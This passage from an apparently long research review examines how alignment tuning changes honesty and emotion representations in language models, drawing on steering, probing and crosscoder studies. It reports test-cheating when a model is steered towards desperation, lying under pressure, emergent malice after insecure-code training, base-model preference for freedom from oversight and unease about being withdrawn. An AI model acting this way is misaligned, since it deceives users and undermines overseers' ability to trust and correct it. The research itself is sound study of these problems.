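| The correctness direction | 70–75% | 71–82% |

The base models' hidden states distinguished true options from false ones far better than the models' own choices did. The activation claim predicts this gap, because the information is present but the model makes little use of it. But tuning closed only a small part of the gap. In the four instruct models, the direction still outscored the models' own choices by 31 to 44 points.

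The direction may work partly because of wording. It comes from labelled TruthfulQA answers, and true answers in that dataset often deny something. On ARC-Challenge, where the options are short answers to science questions, a direction made the same way raised the scores of two base models from 50% to 72% and from 63% to 77%, but added less than 5 points in the other two. Limited knowledge of science may have held back those gains, but easier cues in TruthfulQA's options could also explain this pattern.

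Armstrong and colleagues also used a linear map to transfer the TruthfulQA directions from base to instruct models and from instruct to base. The mapped directions achieved between 93% and 101% of the gain from the receiving model's own direction, so it made little difference to identifying true answers whether the direction came from a base model or an instruct model.

That success depended on the text used to fit the map. Across pairs of instruct models, a map fitted on ordinary questions preserved 77% of the TruthfulQA gain. Adding questions joined to unlabeled candidate answers raised this to 98%, while a map fitted only on mathematics problems preserved 15%. A linear map can carry a vector only to the extent that the texts used to fit it vary along that vector, and if they don't vary along it at all, the fitted map sends it to zero.

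The LLaMA experiment may have this problem, because Dong and colleagues fitted their maps on Wikipedia sentences, which contain no role instructions and few questions with answers. The maps may have lost much of both honesty vectors, and may have lost more of one than the other. Refitting them with role prompts added to the text would show whether the gap between base and instruct vectors persists.

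### Admitting uncertainty and lying under pressure

TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers. Work on other kinds of honesty suggests that tuning doesn't always make a model express what it represents. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how confident models say they are in their answers, which is close to honesty about what they don't know. It starts from the premise that instruct models are more overconfident than base models. Confidence vectors from base models still changed the confidence that instruct models stated, in all three families tested. The paper suggests that instruct models may still have the confidence signal but fail to use it when they write. If so, tuning made the models express the concept less well, which is the opposite of activating it.

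The MASK benchmark tests a model's sincerity by comparing the view it gives under neutral conditions with what it says when pressured to say something else. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B was honest in 53.6% of cases, and that three steering methods raised this to between 75.5% and 81.2%. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also reports gains on MASK in several families of instruct models. So even after full alignment tuning, a model can have a steerable honesty direction and still contradict its own beliefs under pressure nearly half the time.

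These MASK results come only from tuned models. To run the same comparison on base models, researchers would need to apply pressure without relying on instructions, such as through a story in which a character has a reason to lie.

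## How alignment tuning changes the use of emotion concepts

Most of the honesty experiments compare a vector from a base model with one from an instruct model. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) instead used a single set of emotion vectors to study Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. It measured how strongly each vector appeared in the hidden states of the base model and of the finished one. Alignment tuning strengthened some emotions and weakened others, changing which ones the model tends to use.

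### Making 171 emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "smug". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The instructions banned the word and its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it through what a character did, said or physically felt. Stories about fear may still share words such as "trembling", however. Dong and colleagues took a similar precaution with their scenarios.

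Sonnet 4.5 then processed the stories. From the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be clear, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the hidden states. They subtracted the average across all emotions from the average for each one:

vₑ = mₑ − m

Here mₑ is the average hidden state for emotion e, and m is the average over the emotions. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so topic effects should largely cancel.

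The vectors still responded to some features of text that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on neutral dialogues about subjects such as programming and history. They found the main directions in which those hidden states varied, enough to account for half the variation, and removed them from the emotion vectors. Removing a direction u of length 1 from a vector v gives

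v' = v − (v · u)u

In the first section's example, the concept vector was (4, 3), and the second number depended mostly on the question. If neutral text varied along (0, 1), the cleaning step would remove that direction and leave (4, 0). The main findings also held without this step.

In one check, a user said they had taken some amount of Tylenol for back pain, and only the amount varied between prompts. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" score went up and the "calm" score went down. A vector that only detected frightening words would not have responded this way.

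The structure of the vectors also resembles that of human ratings of emotion words, which differ mainly in valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). The direction of greatest variation among the 171 vectors accounts for 26% of the total variation, and the next accounts for 15%. For the 45 emotions also rated by people in an earlier study, positions along the first direction correlated at 0.81 with valence, and positions along the second correlated at 0.66 with arousal.

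Sofroniew and colleagues treat this match as a sanity check because they expect much simpler representations of words to have a similar structure. Hollowell's results with Gemma's embedding tables support that caution. The match suggests that the vectors are reasonable, but it provides little evidence about when or how the model learned them.

### Steering the model's stated preferences

To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers wrote 64 activities, from explaining scientific concepts to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between every two activities, in both orders, which makes 4,032 questions. From the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", they gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, an option rated d points above another should win with probability

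1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

They then added an emotion vector to the hidden states of the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If two activities started with equal ratings, a 212-point increase would raise one's chance of being chosen over the other from 50% to about 77%, and a 303-point decrease would lower it to about 15%.

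The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. Before any steering, some emotions were more active on activities the model preferred, and others on activities it rejected. The stronger this link was for an emotion, the more adding its vector changed the ratings, with a correlation of 0.85. Randomly disturbing the hidden states would be unlikely to produce that pattern. However, adding the "blissful" vector to the description of a dull task may make the model treat it as a more pleasant task, which is not quite the same as liking the original task more.

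An emotion vector can also change behaviour without making the text sound emotional. In seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when steered towards it. In one published example of steering towards desperation, the model's reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion. A judge who rated only tone, as in the Crystal experiment, would have missed this effect.

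### Which emotion the vectors track

The vectors mostly track the emotion that matters for the words the model is processing or about to write, rather than one character's mood through a whole text. When a sentence says that one person is calm and another is not, the vector for calm becomes active again at a later word, such as "her", that refers to the calm person. This happens in the later layers, after the model has had a chance to link "her" to that person.

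Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting mood by training a probe on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their emotions or talked about something else. The probe reached between 39% and 83% accuracy on new examples of the same kinds, while guessing among the 15 emotions would give about 7%. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents contained little recognisable emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

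The researchers tested whether the user's emotion and the Assistant's were distinct by writing eight prompts in which the two should differ. In one, the user plans to drive all night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The vectors' scores at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with their scores at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector was more active at the colon than at the end of the user's message.

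The scores at the colon also predicted the emotional tone of the first 20 tokens of the reply (correlation 0.87) better than scores at the end of the user's message did (0.59). A high sadness score at the colon is therefore better evidence of the tone of the coming reply than of how the user feels.

The model seems to keep the user's emotions separate from the Assistant's by distinguishing the current speaker from the other speaker, rather than by having one set of vectors for users and another for the Assistant. In dialogues where each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion, the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly the same whether the user or the Assistant was speaking, and almost at right angles to the vectors for the other speaker's emotion. Replacing the two speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave similar vectors, as one would expect if the model had learned to represent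 speakers in general and later used the same directions for the Assistant.

A replication with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, found mostly similar results, also by measuring hidden states rather than the model's answers. But in Llama the correlation between the user's emotion and the Assistant position was 0.63. Squaring the correlations shows that the two positions share about 40% of their variation in Llama and 1% in Claude.

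Claude's alignment tuning could have caused this difference, for example by training the model to stay composed when a user is upset. But Llama has also had alignment tuning, and the two models differ in their pre-training. Measuring the same correlation in the base version of each model would show how much of the separation existed before tuning.

### Emotion scores before and after tuning

In the comparison most relevant to the activation claim, Sofroniew and colleagues used neutral questions and emotionally charged prompts suited to an AI assistant, including excessive praise and questions about the model's replacement. They measured the cosine similarity between each emotion vector and the hidden state at the colon before the reply.

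They extracted the vectors from the finished model and used them for both models. The table gives average scores over all prompts for some of the emotions whose scores changed most and for the six emotions that Dong and colleagues studied. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Emotion | Base model | Finished model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
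| Reflective | −0.004 | 0.026 | +0.030 |
| Vulnerable | 0.009 | 0.038 | +0.029 |
| Sad | −0.002 | 0.025 | +0.026 |
| Afraid | −0.009 | 0.002 | +0.011 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 | +0.001 |
| Disgusted | −0.008 | −0.010 | −0.002 |
| Surprised | −0.007 | −0.013 | −0.005 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Exuberant | 0.009 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
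| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

These cosines are small because a hidden state carries a lot of information besides emotion, but the changes are large compared with the differences between emotions. In the base model, the average scores for all 171 emotions lie between −0.028 and 0.035, so the rise in "brooding" is almost two-thirds the width of that range.

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the change as a move towards lower valence and lower arousal, but the full list is more mixed. "Serene", "thankful", "peaceful" and "uneasy" all rose by about 0.02, while unpleasant emotions such as "vindictive" and "smug" fell by more than 0.02. It may be more accurate to say that inward emotions rose, whether peaceful or troubled, and that high spirits and ill will towards others fell.

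"Empathetic" had the highest average score both before and after alignment tuning, rising from 0.035 to 0.050. "Gloomy" changed more, but it started lower and remained below "empathetic".

This measure cannot show whether tuning made the model more emotional overall. Each vector is an emotion's average minus the average over all emotions, so the 171 vectors add up to zero. Their dot products with any hidden state also add up to zero, so a rise for one emotion has to come with falls for others. Cosine similarity also divides by each vector's length, so the cancellation is not exact, but the changes were still nearly balanced. 88 emotions rose, 82 fell and one stayed the same, with an average change of only about 0.001.

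The changes on neutral questions and charged prompts were similar, with a correlation of 0.90 across emotions, although those on charged prompts were somewhat larger. Tuning therefore seems to have altered the Assistant's usual tone and not just its response to difficult situations. The changes also grew in later layers, which fits the idea that they reflect how the model is about to reply.

The replies to individual prompts point the same way:

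| What the user writes | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Base model's reply | Finished model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They have cut off friends and family because the AI understands them better | Weary, gloomy | Elated, jealous | Honoured by their trust, with some concern | Openly concerned about their isolation |
| The AI is "basically perfect" | Brooding, sullen | Jubilant, ecstatic | Flattered, but admits to flaws | Says such praise is uncomfortable |
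| How does it feel about Anthropic withdrawing it? | Brooding, vulnerable | Cheerful, self-confident | Would accept the decision | Says there is something unsettling about obsolescence |

### Whether the emotion vectors come from pre-training

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, says that the model inherits the emotion vectors from pre-training and that alignment tuning shapes how they activate. The evidence that the vectors are inherited is fairly good. Across emotions, the base model's scores correlated with the finished model's at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on charged prompts.

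The steering results are more convincing. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the finished model's vectors to the base model, "blissful" again made activities more attractive and "hostile" made them less so. Each vector's effect correlated with its original correlation with preference about as strongly as before, at 0.87. The base model therefore already responded to these vectors in the expected way. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did the reverse, adding vectors from pre-training to an instruct model, and found that some of the effect survived.

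The preference experiment also shows a change that emotion vectors don't seem to explain. The finished model was much more averse to harmful activities than the base model:

| Activity | Base rating | Finished rating | "Hostile" score, base | "Hostile" score, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help someone defraud elderly people | 1,155 | 583 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| Be free from human oversight | 1,619 | 620 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
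| Help a fugitive evade the police | 1,405 | 740 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

The researchers counted only wins and losses for the base model because its preferences were weaker, so small differences between the ratings mean little, but these differences are hundreds of points. Yet tuning did not strengthen the association between the descriptions and hostility, and the "blissful" scores for the three activities fell only slightly or not at all. Tuning seems to have changed the choice for these activities in some other way.

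Using one set of vectors for both models cannot show whether the directions themselves changed. If the base model's direction for "brooding" differed from the finished model's, the base model's hidden states would score lower on the finished model's vector. Some of the rise in "brooding" might therefore occur because the vector fits the finished model better, not because that model uses the concept more.

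The vectors may fit the base model less well, since the scores range from −0.044 to 0.050 in the finished model, a range about one and a half times as wide as in the base model. But a poorer fit that only shrank the scores would not change their signs, and "brooding" went from negative to positive while "happy" went from positive to negative, so at least some of the change is probably real. Sofroniew and colleagues state that they assume the vectors keep their meaning. Du and colleagues found that this assumption held for truth but failed for refusal, so it needs testing for each concept. Extracting new vectors from the base model with the same stories would test it directly.

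Even with that test, comparing one base model with one finished model could not show when in pre-training the concepts formed, or that they came from stories and conversations written by people. In its reply about being withdrawn, the base model already called itself an AI assistant created by Anthropic. Its training data evidently included text about such assistants, so the model does not cleanly show what a model is like before any contact with the Assistant character.

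### Emotion ratings at six stages of OLMo-3

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares the answers, not the hidden states, of six 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 checkpoints from different stages of training. The study uses 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Each model is prompted to imagine a situation in which it felt a named emotion and then rate that situation on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it needed. A group of 72 people in the United States rated the same scenarios.

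The 17 ratings make each scenario a point in a 17-dimensional space, so each emotion becomes a cloud of points. The study measures the average distance between the clouds of different emotions and the distance between random halves of the same cloud. Its main result is the ratio of the two:

separation = distance between emotions / distance within an emotion

A high ratio means that a model treats all cases of fear alike and very differently from cases of anger. All eight finished models in the main comparison, which came from several developers, had a higher ratio than the human participants.

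In OLMo-3, the distance within each emotion was lower than in people at every stage. The distance between emotions was also lower than in people after the main part of pre-training, then increased most during midtraining. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning made little further difference, but they made the model more decisive, meaning it gave more of the probability to a single rating. A model can become more decisive without changing how it separates fear from anger. For example, if the probability it gives to a rating of 7 rises from 40% to 95%, it may choose 7 both times.

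Midtraining comes before alignment tuning, so the result seems to support the formation claim, though OLMo-3's midtraining data already included instructions. A checkpoint that doesn't understand the task might give nearly every scenario a 6, which would make the distances within and between emotions small. The increase at midtraining could then mean that the model had learned to use rating scales, and that it could already tell the emotions apart before then. Probes or vectors from the same six checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations.

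### Human-like similarity judgements

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, found that instruct models had a clear advantage in matching human similarity judgements. They asked 77 open models questions of the form "Which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?" They used about 35,000 answers from each model to build a map with similar items close together, then measured how well it matched a map built from human judgements. Although the title refers to representations, the models' maps are based entirely on their answers.

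The main test used 128 everyday objects, and a second used 213 emotion words. In both, alignment tuning predicted a closer match with people after the researchers accounted for model size and other properties. The estimated effect was larger for emotion words than for objects (regression coefficients of 0.235 and 0.135). In a few model families with published versions from different training stages, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO) tended to improve the match, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had less effect.

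This looks like activation if the base models already represented how the emotions were related but their answers did not reflect it. FastText, a much simpler system that gives each word a fixed vector, matched human judgements of the objects quite well, so this kind of knowledge does not require alignment tuning. But the task also required the models to follow an instruction and reply with only one of two words. Models that scored higher on a separate test of instruction-following matched people better, with a correlation of 0.68. Base models may therefore have done worse because they answered less reliably, regardless of what they represented about emotions.

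The two studies of answers seem to disagree about whether tuning matters because they measure different things. A model can keep fear and anger the same distance apart throughout tuning while its judgements about which emotions are alike become closer to people's.

### What models say about their own feelings

When a model reports its own feelings, it is doing something different from recognising emotions in a story. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such reports through 66 pre-training checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and through OLMo-2's tuning stages. Her main questions were about consciousness, but the test also included sentences such as "I feel anxious today."

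Base models rarely spoke as an AI. A Pythia model did so in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, and these were accidental. The OLMo-2 base model did so more often, but 74% of those cases came from prompts asking it to continue a story about a chatbot. At the end of pre-training, it wrote about an AI in the third person roughly 17 times as often as it wrote as one. The final instruct model wrote as an AI about twice as often as it wrote about one in the third person.

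Šekrst traced part of this change to the training text. The instruct model's standard denial of consciousness begins with the phrase "as an AI language model." This phrase did not occur in Pythia's pre-training data, and it occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in a corpus that closely matches OLMo-2's. In the supervised fine-tuning examples, it occurred roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens.

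The new statements were inconsistent. When the final model was asked whether it was conscious, 23 of 25 replies were no. When it was told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, 19 of 25 were yes. When it was asked to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human life, with walks by the river and waking to birdsong.

So a few fine-tuning examples can change what a model says about its feelings without changing its emotion vectors. In Claude, both changed when the user asked about being withdrawn. The vector for "brooding" became more active, and the reply described something unsettling. But the researchers measured that vector just before the reply, where its score predicts the reply's tone, so it is not independent evidence that the reply describes a feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of their results imply that the model has subjective experience.

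## What it could mean that alignment tuning activates a concept

The claim that alignment tuning activates honesty does not specify what changes inside the model. At least four changes would look like activation from the outside. In amplification, the direction that represents the concept stays the same, but the model's output depends on it more. In selection, a model that could continue a text as many kinds of speaker comes to continue it as an honest one. In reorientation, the direction changes. In creation, tuning adds a feature that the base model lacked.

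### Four changes in one small model

Suppose that the honesty of a model's replies depends on its hidden state in a very simple way:

output = gain × projection + offset

The projection measures how far the hidden state lies along the concept's direction, and is the dot product of the two when the direction has length 1. The gain sets how much each unit of projection changes the output. The offset covers everything else that affects the output, including the kind of speaker the model defaults to when the prompt doesn't specify one.

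In this example, an ordinary question produces the hidden state (1, 2.83). The base model has direction (1, 0), gain 1 and offset 0, so its output is 1. After tuning, the output is 3. Under each account, a different quantity changes to produce this increase. The last two columns show how much the output rises when a researcher adds a concept vector of length 1 to the tuned model's hidden state.

| Account | What tuning changes | Effect of the base model's vector | Effect of the tuned model's own vector |
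|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The gain, from 1 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Selection | The offset, from 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reorientation | The direction, from (1, 0) to about (0.3, 0.95) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Creation | The gain on a new component, from 0 to 2 | 0 | 2 |

If tuning creates the honesty component, the base model has none, so its output of 1 must come entirely from the offset. After tuning, the question's projection on the new component is 1, so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

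In the reorientation row, the base model's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the new direction. Adding it raises the projection by 0.3, whereas adding the tuned model's vector raises it by 1. The gain multiplies both, so the base model's vector has 30% of the effect of the tuned model's vector at any gain. The rest of the base model's vector is at right angles to the new direction and has no effect in this model.

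Real networks don't follow this rule closely. The earliest persona vectors of Moskvoretskii and colleagues also had cosine similarities of about 0.3 with the final pre-training ones, but their effect in the instruct model ranged from almost none to about two-thirds of the final vectors' effect. The part of a vector at right angles to the final one may have effects of its own, and an instruct model may need strong steering before it writes anything harmful. The 0.3 figure describes how far the directions turned during pre-training, so it can't be used to estimate how far alignment tuning turns them.

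### A larger signal through the same components

Moskvoretskii and colleagues favour a version of amplification, concluding that pre-training sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume". In OLMo-3, though, post-training mostly weakened the effects they measured, and DPO roughly halved the effect of several vectors. For amplification to explain why tuned models seem more honest, there would need to be a case where post-training strengthened the effect.

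The best case is *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, in which Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four instruct models whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (single units in the feed-forward networks) accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. Researchers usually test how important such neurons are by disabling them, but other components often seem to compensate, which makes the disabled neurons look less important than they were.

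Ahmad and colleagues changed the main neurons' values gradually instead. At a dose of λ = 1 the neurons keep their normal values. At 0 they no longer distinguish the statement from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at −1 they take the values they would have for that opposite statement. Within this range, the contribution of each later component roughly followed a straight line:

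contribution = own + γ × λ

This has the same form as the small model, with γ as the gain and "own" as the offset. Suppose a component has own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5. In the intact model it contributes −2, which opposes the correct verdict. At λ = −1 it contributes +1, which supports the correct verdict. The component responds to the main neurons in the same way in both cases, but in an experiment that only disabled those neurons, it would look like a backup that switches on when they fail.

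Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights like the one in the example. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between. The responses levelled off beyond λ = −1, so a linear model describes small changes reasonably well but strong steering poorly.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the four base models, using only statements that both the base and tuned versions judged correctly, and the same backup components responded. In Gemma, all 11 backup components that opposed the verdict in both intact models supported it in both once the dose was large enough. The size of the verdict in the table reflects the gap between the model's scores for "true" and "false" words.

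| Model | Size of verdict, base | Size of verdict, instruct | Lost verdict restored by backups, base | Lost verdict restored by backups, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 8.4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8 | 9.8 | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2 | 18.9 | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.8 | 12.4 | 24–25% | 8–11% |

The backups often had larger effects after tuning, most clearly in Qwen and Mistral. But they restored a smaller share of what was lost, because the verdict as a whole had grown by a factor of three to seven. This roughly fits the idea that tuning amplifies the signal carried by components from pre-training. The growth was uneven, however, so tuning did not multiply everything by the same number.

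Selection could also produce the larger verdict, meaning a larger gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. A base model predicts what some writer would put after a statement, and writers make mistakes. If the base model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 in 10, the gap is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If a tuned model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the gap is about 6.9. The gap would triple even if both models separated true from false statements equally well.

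The two accounts may therefore describe the same change at different levels. Truth is a property of a statement and sincerity of a speaker, but settling on a more reliable speaker would make the output depend more on whether a statement is true, which is an increase in gain. One could test this by showing the base model a series of correct verdicts before each question. If its verdict grew to the size of the instruct model's, selecting a speaker would be enough to explain the difference.

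### Settling on one speaker

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, sets out the selection account in the most detail. It compares a base model to an author who can write many characters. Alignment tuning then refines one of them, the Assistant. The tuned model's reply to a user is roughly what it predicts this character would write.

On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose a base model assigns equal probability to the Assistant being a careful speaker or a careless one. When they don't know an answer, the careful speaker admits it 60% of the time and the careless one 20%. After one example in which the Assistant admits ignorance, the careful speaker is three times as likely as the careless one, which gives it a probability of 75%. After three such examples, the ratio is 27 to 1, and the probability is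 about 96%. The examples change how likely each speaker is without changing how the model represents them.

If tuning activates a concept the model already has, that would explain why narrow training can have broad effects. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code began to say, in unrelated conversations, that it wanted to harm people. Someone who sabotages code without being asked is probably malicious in other ways. The broad effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, since a well-meaning programmer might comply with such a request.

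They make a similar prediction about honesty. A developer may want a model to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) confidential. Training the model to deny knowing the instructions should make the Assistant a character who is more willing to lie elsewhere, while training it to say that it can't reveal them should not. If tuning changed the gain on each concept separately, there would be less reason to expect lying to spread.

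For emotion, Marks and colleagues point to behaviour that tuning seems unlikely to have rewarded. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests, although the researchers know of nothing in Claude's alignment tuning that directly encourages this. They argue that the most likely source is human characters in the pre-training text, who would react that way.

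There is also evidence from hidden states. Marks and colleagues describe research on an "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. Steering a tuned model away from the Assistant's end makes it respond as if it were not an AI. The same direction exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people. The emotion scores in Claude also fit this account. The average "brooding" score went from negative to positive, as it might if the default speaker had changed, whereas a larger gain would have made it more negative.

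The most serious problem with the hidden-state evidence, which Marks and colleagues raise themselves, is that features that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that alignment tuning creates. Researchers would then find mostly reused features even if tuning had created many new ones. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the account covers, and whether some of its goals might come from outside the Assistant character.

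The account is also hard to refute. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant but combined conflicting expectations about how the Assistant would reply. They may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and other behaviour counts as a failed portrayal, few replies could count against it. Predictions made in advance, like the one about confidential instructions, test the account better.

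### How far examples in a prompt can go

If alignment tuning only selects a speaker, a suitable prompt should be able to do the same. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Askell and colleagues put 14 conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The base model then answered as the assistant, with no change to its weights.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, which produced a capable assistant. In their paper, *LIMA*, they proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and alignment tuning teaches it which style and format to use with users.

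Later that year, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues used no tuning at all. They gave base models a fixed prompt with general instructions and three example questions with well-written answers. Strong base models then produced replies comparable to those of their tuned versions. The researchers also compared next-token predictions and found that base and tuned models agreed at most positions in a reply. Many of the differences were in stylistic words, such as those that open an answer or add a warning.

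*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in Gemma 2 2B. The gap between the base and chat models' predictions was more than three times as large near the start of a reply as over the whole reply. Once a reply has begun in an assistant's style, a base model can apparently continue it quite well.

Later work showed that style is only part of what tuning teaches. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that a handful of fine-tuning examples gave models the right style, but scores in mathematics, coding and other skills kept rising as they added more. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao and colleagues found that base models prompted with examples still did worse than instruct models on a conversation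 benchmark, especially when the base models were more capable.

Prompting experiments also show less about where the Assistant comes from than they once did, because recent pre-training text contains many conversations with AI assistants. A base model that answers well after seeing three examples in its prompt may be imitating those conversations rather than drawing on human characters.

None of this work tests whether examples can bring out sincerity. Dong and colleagues only told base models not to lie, and base models may ignore an instruction but follow it once they see examples. A fairer test would start the prompt with conversations in which the assistant corrects popular misconceptions and admits what it doesn't know. If a base model then gave honest answers on new subjects, its earlier dishonesty would be weak evidence that it can't be honest.

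### Whether the direction turns

Refusal is the clearest case of reorientation. In experiments by Du and colleagues, the base model's refusal direction barely resembled the instruct model's and hardly steered the instruct model. In OLMo-3, the harmfulness direction also rotated most during SFT. If honesty behaved like refusal, a weak honesty vector from the base model would reflect a change of direction, and the base model might use its own honesty direction well.

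A low cosine similarity between the two models' directions can also come from noisy measurements. Suppose the true direction is the same in both models, but each estimate has a cosine of only 0.8 with it because it picks up accidental features of the examples. If the errors are unrelated, the two estimates will have a cosine similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which would look like a turn of about 50 degrees. The problem is worse with role prompts, which a base model may not follow. Du and colleagues found almost no turn in the truth direction when they measured it with labelled statements.

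Another approach is to examine the hidden states as a whole. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's hidden states effectively use. They found the directions along which the states vary most, computed the share pᵢ of the total variation along each, and combined the shares into an effective rank:

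effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If the variation is split equally between two directions, the effective rank is 2. If 90% of it lies along one of them, the effective rank is about 1.4.

Li and colleagues found that during pre-training, the effective rank of OLMo and Pythia models fell sharply, rose by a factor of two or three, then fell again. As Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, went through alignment tuning, its effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

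Li and colleagues connect the final fall with a narrower range of answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after reinforcement learning did better than the DPO model when each had 16 attempts at a problem, but the DPO model did better when each had 256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made some solutions more likely at the expense of others that the model could already find, which resembles selection. But Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and a result about mathematical solutions may not apply to speakers.

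Effective rank can't show whether a concept's direction changed. If tuning rotated all the hidden states together, or doubled their length, every share pᵢ would stay the same and so would the effective rank. A change in a single concept's direction could also have little effect on it, because important information often lies in directions with little variation. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variation from Pythia-1B, its accuracy on science questions stayed at about 85%, but it fell to 22.5% when they kept only those ten.

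### Features that only the chat model seems to have

Crosscoders offer a more direct test of creation. Minder and colleagues trained one on hidden states from the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. As in the crosscoders for pre-training checkpoints, each feature has one strength for a given token and a separate column for each model. To see whether a feature belonged to only one model, they compared the lengths of its two columns:

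Δ = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger of the two)

A feature whose chat and base columns are equally long has Δ = 0.5. If the chat column has length 1 and the base column has length 0.1, then Δ = 0.95. A feature with Δ above 0.9 counts as chat-only.

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features found by the standard method turned out to be artefacts of how the crosscoder learns, so the count is weaker evidence for creation than it seems. Training penalises long columns, so when a feature is present but weak in the base model, the crosscoder may shrink its base column to zero. The crosscoder may also rebuild the base model's version of a feature from several other features, which also leaves the feature with no base column.

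To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's hidden states. Suppose the feature's chat column is (2, 0), and at a token where its strength is 1, the hidden state is (2, 3) in the chat model and (1.6, 3) in the base model. The best-fitting multiple of the column is 1 for the chat state and 0.8 for the base state, so the ratio is 0.8. The feature is therefore almost as strong in the base model, whatever the length of its base column. A truly chat-only feature should have a ratio near zero. The researchers calculated this ratio separately for the part of the hidden state that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed, and required both ratios to be low.

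Most of the 3,176 features failed this test. The researchers then trained a second crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch instead of penalising column length. It found far fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed the test. The two methods differed in the same way on Llama 3 chat models and on models that others had tuned with reinforcement learning.

Some of the surviving features are relevant to honesty and emotion. One responds when the user states something false, and others respond to the limits of the model's knowledge. Another responds to questions about the model's own experiences and feelings. Its peak strength is 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Several are involved in refusal, with different triggers such as requests for dangerous instructions or remarks that stereotype a group.

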